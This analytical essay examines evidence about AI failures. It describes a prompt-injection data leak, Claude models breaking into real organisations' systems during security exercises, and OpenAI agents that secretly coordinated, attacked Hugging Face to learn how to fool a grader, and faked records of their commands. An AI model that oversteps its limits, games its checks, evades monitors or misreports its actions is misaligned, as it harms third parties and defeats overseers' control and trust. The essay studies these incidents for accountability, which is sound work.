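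Outsiders seldom have the records they need to explain an accident. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let a malicious email extract confidential data. Public documents show that hidden instructions in the email worked, but not whether the model misidentified them as the user's or identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. The two failures need different fixes, and without the logs an outsider can't tell whether Microsoft's patch addressed the right one. Many developers delete logs after a set period, and some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing.

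Two investigations from the summer of 2026 had far better records to work from. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. A few weeks later, in September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about break-ins by its own models.

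| | Anthropic | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | The developer | Three outside researchers |
| Activity logs | Transcripts with chains of thought | About 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, most with small gaps |
| Could run the main model again | Yes | No |
| Could study its training | Yes | No |

### Replaying the Claude incidents

The Claude models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In seven runs, which Anthropic groups into four incidents, they broke into the systems of real organisations.

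The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came out in July and covered three of the four incidents. It treated them as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real targets for part of the exercise and attacked them. The main evidence was that the models kept describing the internet as simulated in their chains of thought. In September Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

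Much of the new evidence came from replays. The researchers took a transcript up to a chosen moment, changed one thing in it, and let the model continue from there many times. Investigators can therefore come close to rerunning a language model's failure with a single change, which they cannot do for a car crash like the one in Tempe.

In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software to a public repository. If the July explanation is right and the model took the internet for a simulation, signs that the internet was real should have made it hold back. Anthropic replayed the incident with such signs added just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. The July explanation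 therefore fails a hoop test, though not completely. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and they judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, only about 1 percent of the model's actions were followed by a clear judgement of this kind. The model was evidently capable of the right judgement, but something about being in the middle of the task made it favour the convenient one. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning* and names recklessness as the other fault. The model also stopped in 90 percent of replays when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only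 40 percent when three of its own turns came in between.

The case of an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, was outwardly similar but had a different cause. This model wrote that its target was a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise because its name was almost the same as the fictional one's. It went on to engage with the company's system in 69 percent of unaltered replays and in 67 percent of replays with extra proof that the company was real. The rate fell to 23 percent with a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with an explicit prohibition from the operator. A database would probably list both incidents under the same heading, but fixing only the first model's reasoning about simulations would not have addressed the cause of the second.

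Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it did find a likely contributor. It had left out of the model's training some exercises that teach models to respect limits, such as ones that reward a model only if it accepts that a task is impossible. Staff had weak evidence that these exercises made models lazier. The company later took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and finished its training with more of these exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, this copy averaged about 2.8 in simulated scenarios and the released model about 4.1. The experiment tested the suspected cause directly, which few accident investigators can do, though it relied on simulations and used other models to grade the answers.

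The replays have weaknesses too. They start from transcripts in which the model may already be misbehaving, and in longer replays another Claude model has to simulate the outside world's replies. Anthropic was also investigating its own product. It has since signed an agreement with METR for an outside investigation, which gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from beyond the dates of the incidents.

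Chains of thought can mislead automated monitors as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, but about half with the chain of thought removed. The monitor had apparently accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a security benchmark called ExploitGym, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them had discovered how to leave each other messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

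The Decoder had reported in July, from OpenAI's first disclosure, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. That would mean the agents lacked the solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that days before the attack, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to compute the secret codes that served as proof of success. The agents also wrote that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained by cheating. Most of their effort, including the attack, went into learning how that grader worked so that they could fool it, although OpenAI was not using such a check. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title as the full report, adds that some agents did give finding solutions as a reason, so the first account was more incomplete than false.

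Wijk and colleagues suggest that the benchmark set this off. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the task requires. An agent with an impossible task searches widely for a way to cheat, and that search led some agents to the shared software store where they could leave messages. The chains of thought fit this account, and one of Anthropic's replays also supports it. In one Claude incident, a model had lost its assigned target before it turned to real systems. When Anthropic replayed that moment and told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns every time.

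However, the same mistake is possible here as with the shuttle flights, because nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board. To test whether impossible tasks made agents more likely to use the board, we would need to know what share of the tens of thousands of agents that never used it also had impossible tasks. If that share were the same as among the agents that did use it, the impossible tasks would explain much less than they seem to.

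The investigators could not settle the matter by experiment either, because about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated and locked away. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, has a section on *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Anthropic has indirect evidence from a simplified simulation of the attack. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a variant it had deliberately trained to reward-hack did so in 38 percent of runs. This makes reward hacking a plausible cause, although the variant was Anthropic's model rather than OpenAI's and the setting was much simpler.

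Wijk and colleagues also had to consider whether the agents had falsified their own records, which was not a concern with the car in Tempe. They found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which agents had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge that they might have missed a more ambitious falsification. In addition, OpenAI copied the message board only after agents had gained control of the system that stored it.

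There were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, which was too much for three people to read in six days on site. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, although about 5 percent of the attacking agents had run on the same model. It made mistakes that they noticed only later, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not say clearly that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose.

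The terms of access also limited the findings. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove anything that was not public, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they write that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting but not their substantive conclusions. The NTSB, by contrast, investigates under a mandate from Congress and does not depend on being invited back. OpenAI's own report covers the periods before and after the attack (Fortune, 2026), but Wijk and colleagues had not seen it before publication and did not check its claims.

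### From one case to others

Even if an investigation identifies the cause of an accident correctly, its finding may or may not apply to other systems, or to the same system a week later. The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg defended the use of single cases in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006). He relied mainly on the *critical case*, which researchers choose because its result has implications for many others. In one of his examples, a clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents were damaging workers' brains. It looked for a workplace that followed every safety rule, rather than sampling workplaces at random, and reasoned that if workers suffered damage even there, workers in less careful places probably did too.

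Tempe can serve as a critical case for the claim that a human operator is an adequate backup for test software, because the conditions were favourable. The operator was experienced, sober and rested, the road was lit and dry, and the drive had lasted about 19 minutes. The backup still failed, and this one case is enough to refute the claim that a trained operator will catch the software's errors. No company should assume that the backup will work on a long night shift in the rain.

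But the clinic picked its workplace before it knew the result, whereas the NTSB investigated Tempe because somebody had died, so the case was selected for its failure. Lapses like this operator's may be rare on the uneventful drives that nobody investigated. The failure is more surprising because conditions were favourable, but that isn't evidence that such failures are common. Flyvbjerg himself accepts that large samples provide breadth that a case study lacks.

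A single run can also make a model look safer than it is. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic as saying in July that only the most recent of the three incidents included the behavior it most wanted, in which a model recognised a real target and stopped without prompting. Anthropic rightly warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. When it later replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of attempts, so the original transcript was an accurate record of a rare outcome.

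To get from a cause to a frequency, we can split the question in two:

rate of harm = how often the conditions arise × how often harm follows when they do

A case study identifies the conditions that led to an accident, and replays can estimate how often harm follows under those conditions. Estimating how often the conditions arise requires other evidence. The Claude incidents show how far apart the resulting numbers can be. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. That figure is probably too high for any fixed environment, since an automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour. The July search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet and found six runs with a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. Both figures may be roughly right, since the search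 included many models, most of them presumably working on tasks they could solve. The search also missed some transcripts that it should have included. A customer cannot learn from either figure how often an agent at work will face an impossible task with an open route to somebody else's system and no way to give up.

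## General arguments built from chosen cases

People who make general arguments about machine learning rarely cite investigations as thorough as these. More often they describe one or two failures from the news and conclude that machine learning systems are unsafe. How strongly one report supports that conclusion depends on how many times people used the system.

### What one report is worth

Suppose people use a system 10 million times and report one failure in ten. If it fails once in 10,000 uses, there will be about 1,000 failures and 100 reports, so at least one report is almost certain. If it fails once in a million uses, there will be about ten failures and one report. With *N* uses, a failure rate *p* and a reported share *r*, and if failures are independent,

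chance of at least one report ≈ 1 − e^(−*Npr*)

For the safer system, this probability is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 percent. One report is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to come from the worse system as from the safer one. Someone who initially thought the two failure rates equally likely should now give the worse one a probability of about 61 percent.

The figures change a lot with the amount of use:

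| Uses | Chance of a report if 1 in 10,000 fails | If 1 in a million fails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 95 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1% | 64 to 1 |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 10.5 to 1 |
| 10 million | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 million | almost 100% | over 99.9% | 1 to 1 |

We can learn almost nothing about the failure rate of a product that millions of people use every day from one failure report, whereas the same report from a small pilot would be a serious warning about the rate.

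This assumes we know only that *at least* one report exists. Knowing there was *exactly* one after 10 million uses would be overwhelming evidence for the safer system, because the worse one should have produced about 100. But people who describe a failure rarely mention how many other reports they could have chosen from.

More cases make stronger evidence if they all come from the same system. The chance that the safer system would produce ten or more reports in 10 million uses is only about one in nine million. But general arguments usually take each case from a different system. A hundred systems as safe as that one, with 10 million uses each, would produce about 100 reports in total, and a critic could write a book about the worst ten.

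If someone thought a failure was impossible, one genuine report proves them wrong, however much the system has been used. But the report may be false. If there is a 2 percent chance that such a story would circulate even if nothing had happened, the story favours a one-in-a-million failure rate over no failures at all by about 32 to 1. If that chance is 50 percent, the ratio drops to about 1.6 to 1.

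### The tanks and the drone

In a story that many computing students have heard, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies the researchers' photographs perfectly but does no better than chance on new ones. Someone then notices that the researchers had photographed the tanks on sunny days and the empty woods on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

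In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected many versions of this story and found no primary source for any of them. The versions differ in almost every detail. In some, the tanks were photographed in sunshine, while in others the empty forest was, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed the way the film was developed. The dates range from the 1960s to the 1991 Gulf War. The philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus probably did the most to spread the story. He called it a "legend" in a 1992 article with Stuart Dreyfus. His book of the same year has nearly the same passage but, according to *Detecting Tanks*, without that word.

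Gwern's best guess is that the rumour began with a question from the audience at a talk. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a system for the US Army that looked for tanks in aerial photographs. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in a 2013 email that about half a century earlier he had stood up after a talk on such a system and suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. Kanal's 1964 paper reports no such failure, and an earlier study for the project had considered how to correct for brightness. Kanal also remembered that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would have made the rumour harder to correct. This reconstruction relies on old memories, and Gwern inferred that the talk Fredkin attended was about Kanal's system.

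The many retellings of this story add no evidence, because they appear to copy one another. Even the AI Incident Database includes it, as *Incident 29*, with the label "potentially apocryphal".

The kind of failure the tank story describes does happen, though. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Gwern quotes, admitted to making the same mistake in a project to recognise 54 classes of insect. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. A map of which parts of each image influenced the classifier showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects. This example has a named witness and a physical explanation, so it supports the claim for which people usually cite the tank story, that such failures occur.

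We can't tell from either story how common the problem is. Gwern thinks people exaggerate the problem, and cites a 2011 experiment in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 percent on a different collection of images. That is a large loss, but not the total failure described in the legend. Gwern also argues that if the problem were common and serious, people would have plenty of real examples from deployed systems to tell instead. This argument is weaker, because companies have little reason to publicise such mistakes, so we'd expect few reports even if the problem were fairly common.

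The tank story took decades to trace, but a similar story about a drone was corrected within days. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test at a conference in London. In his account, an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying air defences and killed its operator when told not to attack. DroneXL (2023) reported this as a real simulation. An Air Force spokesperson then told The War Zone that the Air Force had run no such simulation. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces a correction in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the test was a thought experiment from outside the military. According to a news report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023), the confusion began when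 a blog post from the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, circulated online.

Hamilton added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but without an experiment his evidence is a theoretical argument about badly chosen rewards, which the story only illustrates. The Claude break-ins are a real case of a system going beyond its limits, and there are transcripts of them.

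### The school in Minab

Sometimes an event certainly happened, but people dispute who or what was responsible for it. The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab.

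Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Palantir's statement is about its software, while the charge of over-reliance is about the people who used it, so both could be true. Over-reliance would still count against the safety of the deployed system, which includes its users. Outdated intelligence could also mislead a military that used no AI. Until published findings separate these factors, the strike is evidence of a terrible harm in a war in which the military used AI, but not of how much the AI contributed.

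### A catalogue of products that failed

Some general arguments use much better evidence. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who debate AI policy too often assume that AI products work. For example, people may ask whether a hiring tool is fair without first asking whether it can identify good employees.

The group started with a public repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies, which journalism professionals helped compile. It kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was supposedly AI or data-driven and its failure had caused the reported harm. It sorted the failures into four types: impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face; engineering mistakes; problems that appear only after deployment; and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. It then illustrated each type with well-known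 cases.

Raji and colleagues deliberately chose cases of failure, which is a sensible way to find out what kinds of failure exist. These cases can't support the paper's opening claim that deployed AI systems "often do not work", because that would also require a count of the systems that did work. The paper's main conclusion, that we cannot take it for granted that AI products work, is safer, because a few dozen well-documented failures of products that governments and companies relied on are enough to show this. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the automated benefit systems they discuss don't use machine learning.

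Some of the cases report the total number of decisions the system made. In 2015 the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for people who had sat English tests in the UK for others. It classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent. If those rates apply to the tests classified as invalid, between about 340 and 10,000 of those results were wrong. This estimate is very imprecise, but it covers every test the system judged, not just the ones that made the news.

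Chosen cases are also good for finding gaps in a theory. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares an influential list of AI safety problems with real events, including the Uber crash in Tempe and a fatal Tesla crash in Florida. In both cars, a person could have overridden the software but did not do so in time. The paper concludes that such lists don't adequately cover how people use safety features. One or two cases that fit the list badly are enough to show this.

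But even a well-documented case can change when it is retold. The NTSB linked Uber's "inadequate safety culture" only to the contributing factors in the Tempe crash, whereas Raji and Dobbe write that the NTSB declared it the official cause. The difference is small, but it favours their argument.

### Eight systems and seven flaws

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, go further by combining cases with a theory of why a whole category of systems should fail. They use *predictive optimization* to mean using machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. For example, COMPAS estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, and US courts use it when deciding whom to release before trial.

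The group searched 387 news articles, papers, competition pages and other sources and found 47 possible examples. It chose eight that were in wide use, had serious consequences for people and were documented well enough to assess. It also selected seven flaws, which the table illustrates with the paper's own examples.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student predicted to drop out may simply be moving to another city |
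| The measured target differs from the real aim | A tool for finding patients with high medical needs predicts their healthcare costs |
| The training data differ from the cases in use | In some places that use one pre-trial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS, with 137 inputs, is about as accurate as a formula with two |
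| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS's false alarms fall disproportionately on Black defendants |
| People can't contest decisions | Families had no way to correct risk scores that a glitch in a child-welfare tool had distorted |
| People adapt to the measure | Job applicants fill their CVs with keywords from the advertisement |

Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws come from steps that every developer of such a system must take, such as choosing what to predict and finding data. They therefore predicted that every flaw would affect every application, and report some evidence for all 56 combinations. For 22 of them, earlier research had found the flaw in that application. Two much-studied systems, COMPAS and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for child welfare, account for 12 of these. The other 34 are marked as partial because the evidence comes from a similar application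 or from the group's own analysis. Wang and colleagues say that the partial marks reflect secrecy and a lack of research, and don't mean the evidence is weak. Even if this explains the gaps, the evidence for those 34 combinations remains incomplete.

Wang and colleagues conclude from this that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate". At present, campaigners and researchers have to show that each new system does harm. Their proposal would instead require developers and deployers to answer 27 questions about the seven flaws, and would stop them from going ahead without good answers. The abstract of the 2024 journal version makes a slightly different claim, that the category fails "on its own terms", a phrase already used in the earlier draft.

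### The charge of cherry-picking

Two of the four authors, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, later published the book *AI Snake Oil*. The book makes the stronger claim that AI for predicting people's behaviour will probably never work, as quoted in Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*. In a Goodreads review, Jason Furman called the book "a one-sided review of the evidence" and complained that it did not compare AI with the alternatives.

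The paper answers the first complaint well. The group chose the eight applications for their importance, not because they had failed, and published its selection steps. AI as Normal Technology's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, written by two of the group, also claims only that the analysis "hints" at similar flaws throughout the category. The selection still isn't neutral, because one source was the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the New York Times, and journalists and academics tend to document controversial systems more thoroughly than uneventful ones.

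A bigger problem is that the test is too easy to pass. Even a system that did far more good than harm would make imperfect predictions from imperfect data, and people would try to game it. Finding these flaws in all eight systems therefore does little to show whether the category is harmful or useful but imperfect. To show that, the group would have needed to measure how severe each flaw was and compare the systems' results with those of other ways of deciding.

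Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, makes the second complaint at length. He argues that human decisions are also biased, inconsistent and open to gaming, as when defendants wear suits to court. He uses one of the same cases as Wang and colleagues, the tool that predicted healthcare costs and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. They use it to illustrate a recurring flaw, but Inzlicht considers it a success because researchers found the bias and largely removed it by changing the algorithm, whereas correcting a doctor's judgement would be much harder. The case supports both points, but neither shows whether such tools usually improve on human decisions.

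Inzlicht believes that algorithms usually judge better than people, and cites decades of research in which they outperformed people's overall impressions. But much of his argument is about simple scoring rules, and good results for those don't show that a particular commercial product works. Wang and colleagues have comparative evidence for two of the eight systems they discuss. In one study, COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. In another, the Allegheny tool's recommendations differed more by race than those made before its introduction.

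The proposal about the burden of proof withstands most of these objections because it doesn't depend on showing that most such systems do harm. It requires only that the flaws are likely enough to be worth checking for, that mistakes are serious, and that developers are better placed than outsiders to check. The eight cases support these three claims reasonably well. Wang and colleagues also accept that low-stakes uses, such as choosing whom to show travel adverts, need less justification, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse.

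### Success stories

Vendors choose cases too, and the same calculation applies to them. Suppose a company has sold a useless product to 200 hospitals, and one hospital in 20 happens to improve noticeably for other reasons. The company will have about ten success stories to put on its website, and the chance that it has at least one is over 99.9 percent. A product that helped half its customers would also be almost certain to produce one, so readers can't use a single success story to tell the two products apart. If the company had only one customer, a success story would be ten times as likely with the good product as with the useless one.

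Accuracy figures can be selective as well. Epic claimed scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but outside researchers later measured 0.63 on the same scale. Wang and colleagues report that Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version after that study and a series of news reports. The developers of the Allegheny tool said its accuracy was comparable to a mammogram's, then found that their early estimates were too high because of *data leakage*, in which a model gets information during training that it should not have. Microsoft announced in 2018 that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as humans. According to Raji and colleagues, outside researchers found that this did not hold when they judged whole documents or compared the software with expert translators.

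These three chosen cases can't show how often vendors exaggerate. But vendors have less excuse than their critics for relying on chosen cases. An outsider who hears about one failure usually can't find out how many times people have used the product. The vendor has a list of its customers, and a hospital considering the product can ask for results from all of them, including any that stopped using it.

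## Public databases of AI incidents

Nobody can list everyone who uses AI, so several groups instead collect all the failures they can find in public sources. This avoids some of the bias in hand-picked cases, since no author chooses the entries to suit an argument. But these collections can still only include failures that have become public.

The best known collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which Sean McGregor began in 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) names aviation and nuclear power as the database's models because those industries systematically record their failures and learn from them. The OECD runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor to provide evidence for policymakers. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository takes submissions from the public. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model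 to sort the AIID's entries into new categories and adds no events of its own. The Agent Incident Registry of Kumar and colleagues has the narrowest scope of the five.

The table's definitions come from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The first two counts come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and date from about May 2026. The AIAAIC figure is the number of entries that Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) analysed in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, so the whole repository may be larger.

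| Database | What it includes | Where entries come from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harms and near harms involving an AI system | Volunteers send in mostly news articles, and human editors decide | 1,460 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could | A language model filters clusters of news articles | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
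| AIAAIC | Public events that cause or could cause harm | Public submissions and manual selection | 1,478 entries analysed |
| MIT tracker | Same as the AIID | The AIID | Same as the AIID |
| Agent Incident Registry | Attacks on AI agents, failures of agents, and demonstrated weaknesses | A search of 17 kinds of source, with human review | 487 records |

The definitions differ most on near misses. If a driverless car stops a foot short of a cyclist, the AIID can list that as an incident, but the OECD monitor could list it only as a hazard. We also can't add the databases' totals together, because some events appear in more than one database. Popchanovska and colleagues pooled 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor without removing these duplicates.

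### From an event to an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to appear in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

Many events never reach a database because nobody notices them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Even a complete log doesn't help if nobody reads it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

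Other events go unrecorded because the victims never learn that a machine was involved. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. A fatal crash of a driverless car in the United States, by contrast, meets nearly every condition for being recorded.

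Small differences at each filter compound into a large difference in the database. As an invented example, suppose dramatic incidents have an 80 percent chance of passing each of the six filters and quiet ones have a 50 percent chance. Then 26 percent of the dramatic incidents would reach the database (0.8⁶), but only 1.6 percent of the quiet ones (0.5⁶). If the two kinds of incident were equally common, the database would contain about 17 dramatic entries for every quiet one.

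The fifth filter depends on a small number of people. By about May 2026, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors come across an article and send it in. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They suspect that this partly reflects the interests of a few editors, who submitted many of the reports in that category. One prolific contributor told them that they stopped looking for more articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it got.

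### One incident or many

Editors then have to decide whether a report describes an incident and whether the database already has it. The AIID accepts an event if there is a plausible argument that harm occurred, so an entry records an allegation. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents to find those that were hardest to edit. Several of them had worked on the database or its classifications, but the paper doesn't overstate the database's quality.

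Some of the hardest cases to record have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused many families of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations because some of the children went into foster care. An editor could enter this as one incident or as a separate incident for every family, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) lists it as one.

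Repetition causes a similar problem, because an entry adds one to the total however many events it covers. A chatbot with millions of users can make the same kind of false statement to thousands of them. Richards and colleagues counted 41 incidents in the AIID in which Tesla cars crashed, but another entry covers a government investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues also discuss harms to society as a whole. In one example, a recommendation system showed claims of election fraud mostly to people who already doubted the election, though perhaps no single viewer suffered an identifiable harm.

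Finally, editors often can't establish what happened. They work from public sources, which rarely describe the system in any detail, and sometimes the developer doesn't have the information either. Paeth and colleagues consider it impossible in many cases to know whether the harm would have occurred without the AI system. Most entries therefore can't support a causal claim as the investigation of the Tempe crash did.

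Software that groups news articles into incidents can greatly overcount them. The OECD monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may treat an article that appears a week later as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The search covered only one topic, and overcounting is probably worse there than for most topics because the lawsuits are long-running. Still, overcounting helps explain why the OECD monitor has six times as many incidents as the AIID.

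### Sorting the entries

Someone has to classify the incidents in a database to show what kinds of failure it contains. At the time of the study by Paeth and colleagues, people had classified 214 AIID incidents by type of harm and 188 by technical cause, and no classification covered the whole database. Better definitions and more specific questions reduced disagreement among the classifiers but didn't remove it, partly because people from different backgrounds see different things as harmful.

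MIT's tracker uses a language model to label every entry in the AIID. The model reportedly agrees with the expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, which is reassuring, but the labels still carry the experts' uncertainty. MIT calls the resulting patterns indicative. According to the labels, about half of the incidents were intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved was to make deepfake videos. The total number of incidents could therefore rise because of fraud even if every medical and driving system were getting safer.

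Popchanovska and colleagues tested this kind of automated reading more openly. They had one language model extract the actions that companies and others took after each incident, and a different one compare a sample of the results with the original articles. The second model judged 325 of 375 extracted statements (87 percent) to be faithful. Most of the unfaithful ones had dropped a hedge or an attribution, so that a company's claim about what it had done was recorded as fact. This is a serious mistake in a database of allegations. The errors were concentrated in articles that weren't in English. Because the judge was also a language model, it may have missed some errors.

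Kumar and colleagues instead had people label the records of the Agent Incident Registry. One curator labelled them and a second checked them all, but the second could see the first one's labels, so they couldn't measure how often two people would agree independently. For 113 of the 487 records, they marked it as debatable whether the agent itself had acted. Of the records where it did, 33 percent involved real harm, but that share could be from 27 to 42 percent depending on how one settles the debatable cases.

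### Patterns across whole databases

Even correct labels can produce a misleading pattern. In the Agent Incident Registry, 8 percent of the records about AI assistants involve real harm, compared with 54 percent of those about fully autonomous agents. This difference does not by itself show that autonomy makes agents more harmful. The table uses the registry's figures for generative AI systems in which the agent acted, and splits them by how the event came to light.

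| Records with real harm | Assistants | Fully autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world attacks, and failures with no attacker | 6 of 7 | 30 of 33 |
| Weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated | 1 of 76 | 2 of 26 |
| All | 7 of 83 | 32 of 59 |

Within each row the difference is small or rests on very few cases. Most of the gap in the last row arises because security researchers, who usually demonstrate a weakness without hurting anyone, published 76 of the 83 records about assistants. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records behind this comparison. These records therefore can't show that autonomy is dangerous, though it may well be.

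Richards and colleagues studied how people responded after a harm, a question that suits this kind of data better. They accepted that news reports rarely contain enough detail for engineers to learn from. The Tempe crash is an exception, and a 2022 study was able to identify 24 sources of risk from it because regulators had published their investigations. Richards and colleagues used all 962 incidents in the AIID in March 2025 and closely read the 48 that had a report tagged as an official response by the developer or deployer.

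Richards and colleagues found that 97 percent of the 163 tagged reports weren't official responses. Most recorded what victims, legislators or other people did, or quoted a company's reply to a journalist. Only five were proactive statements by the responsible organisation, such as Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had begun posting racist messages within a day of its release. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, made up 9 percent of the database but 29 percent of the incidents with tagged responses. They suggest that people mobilise when there is nobody to hold accountable. This is plausible, and their account of a New Jersey school where students circulated fake nude images of classmates is an example, but the 29 percent is only 14 of 48 incidents.

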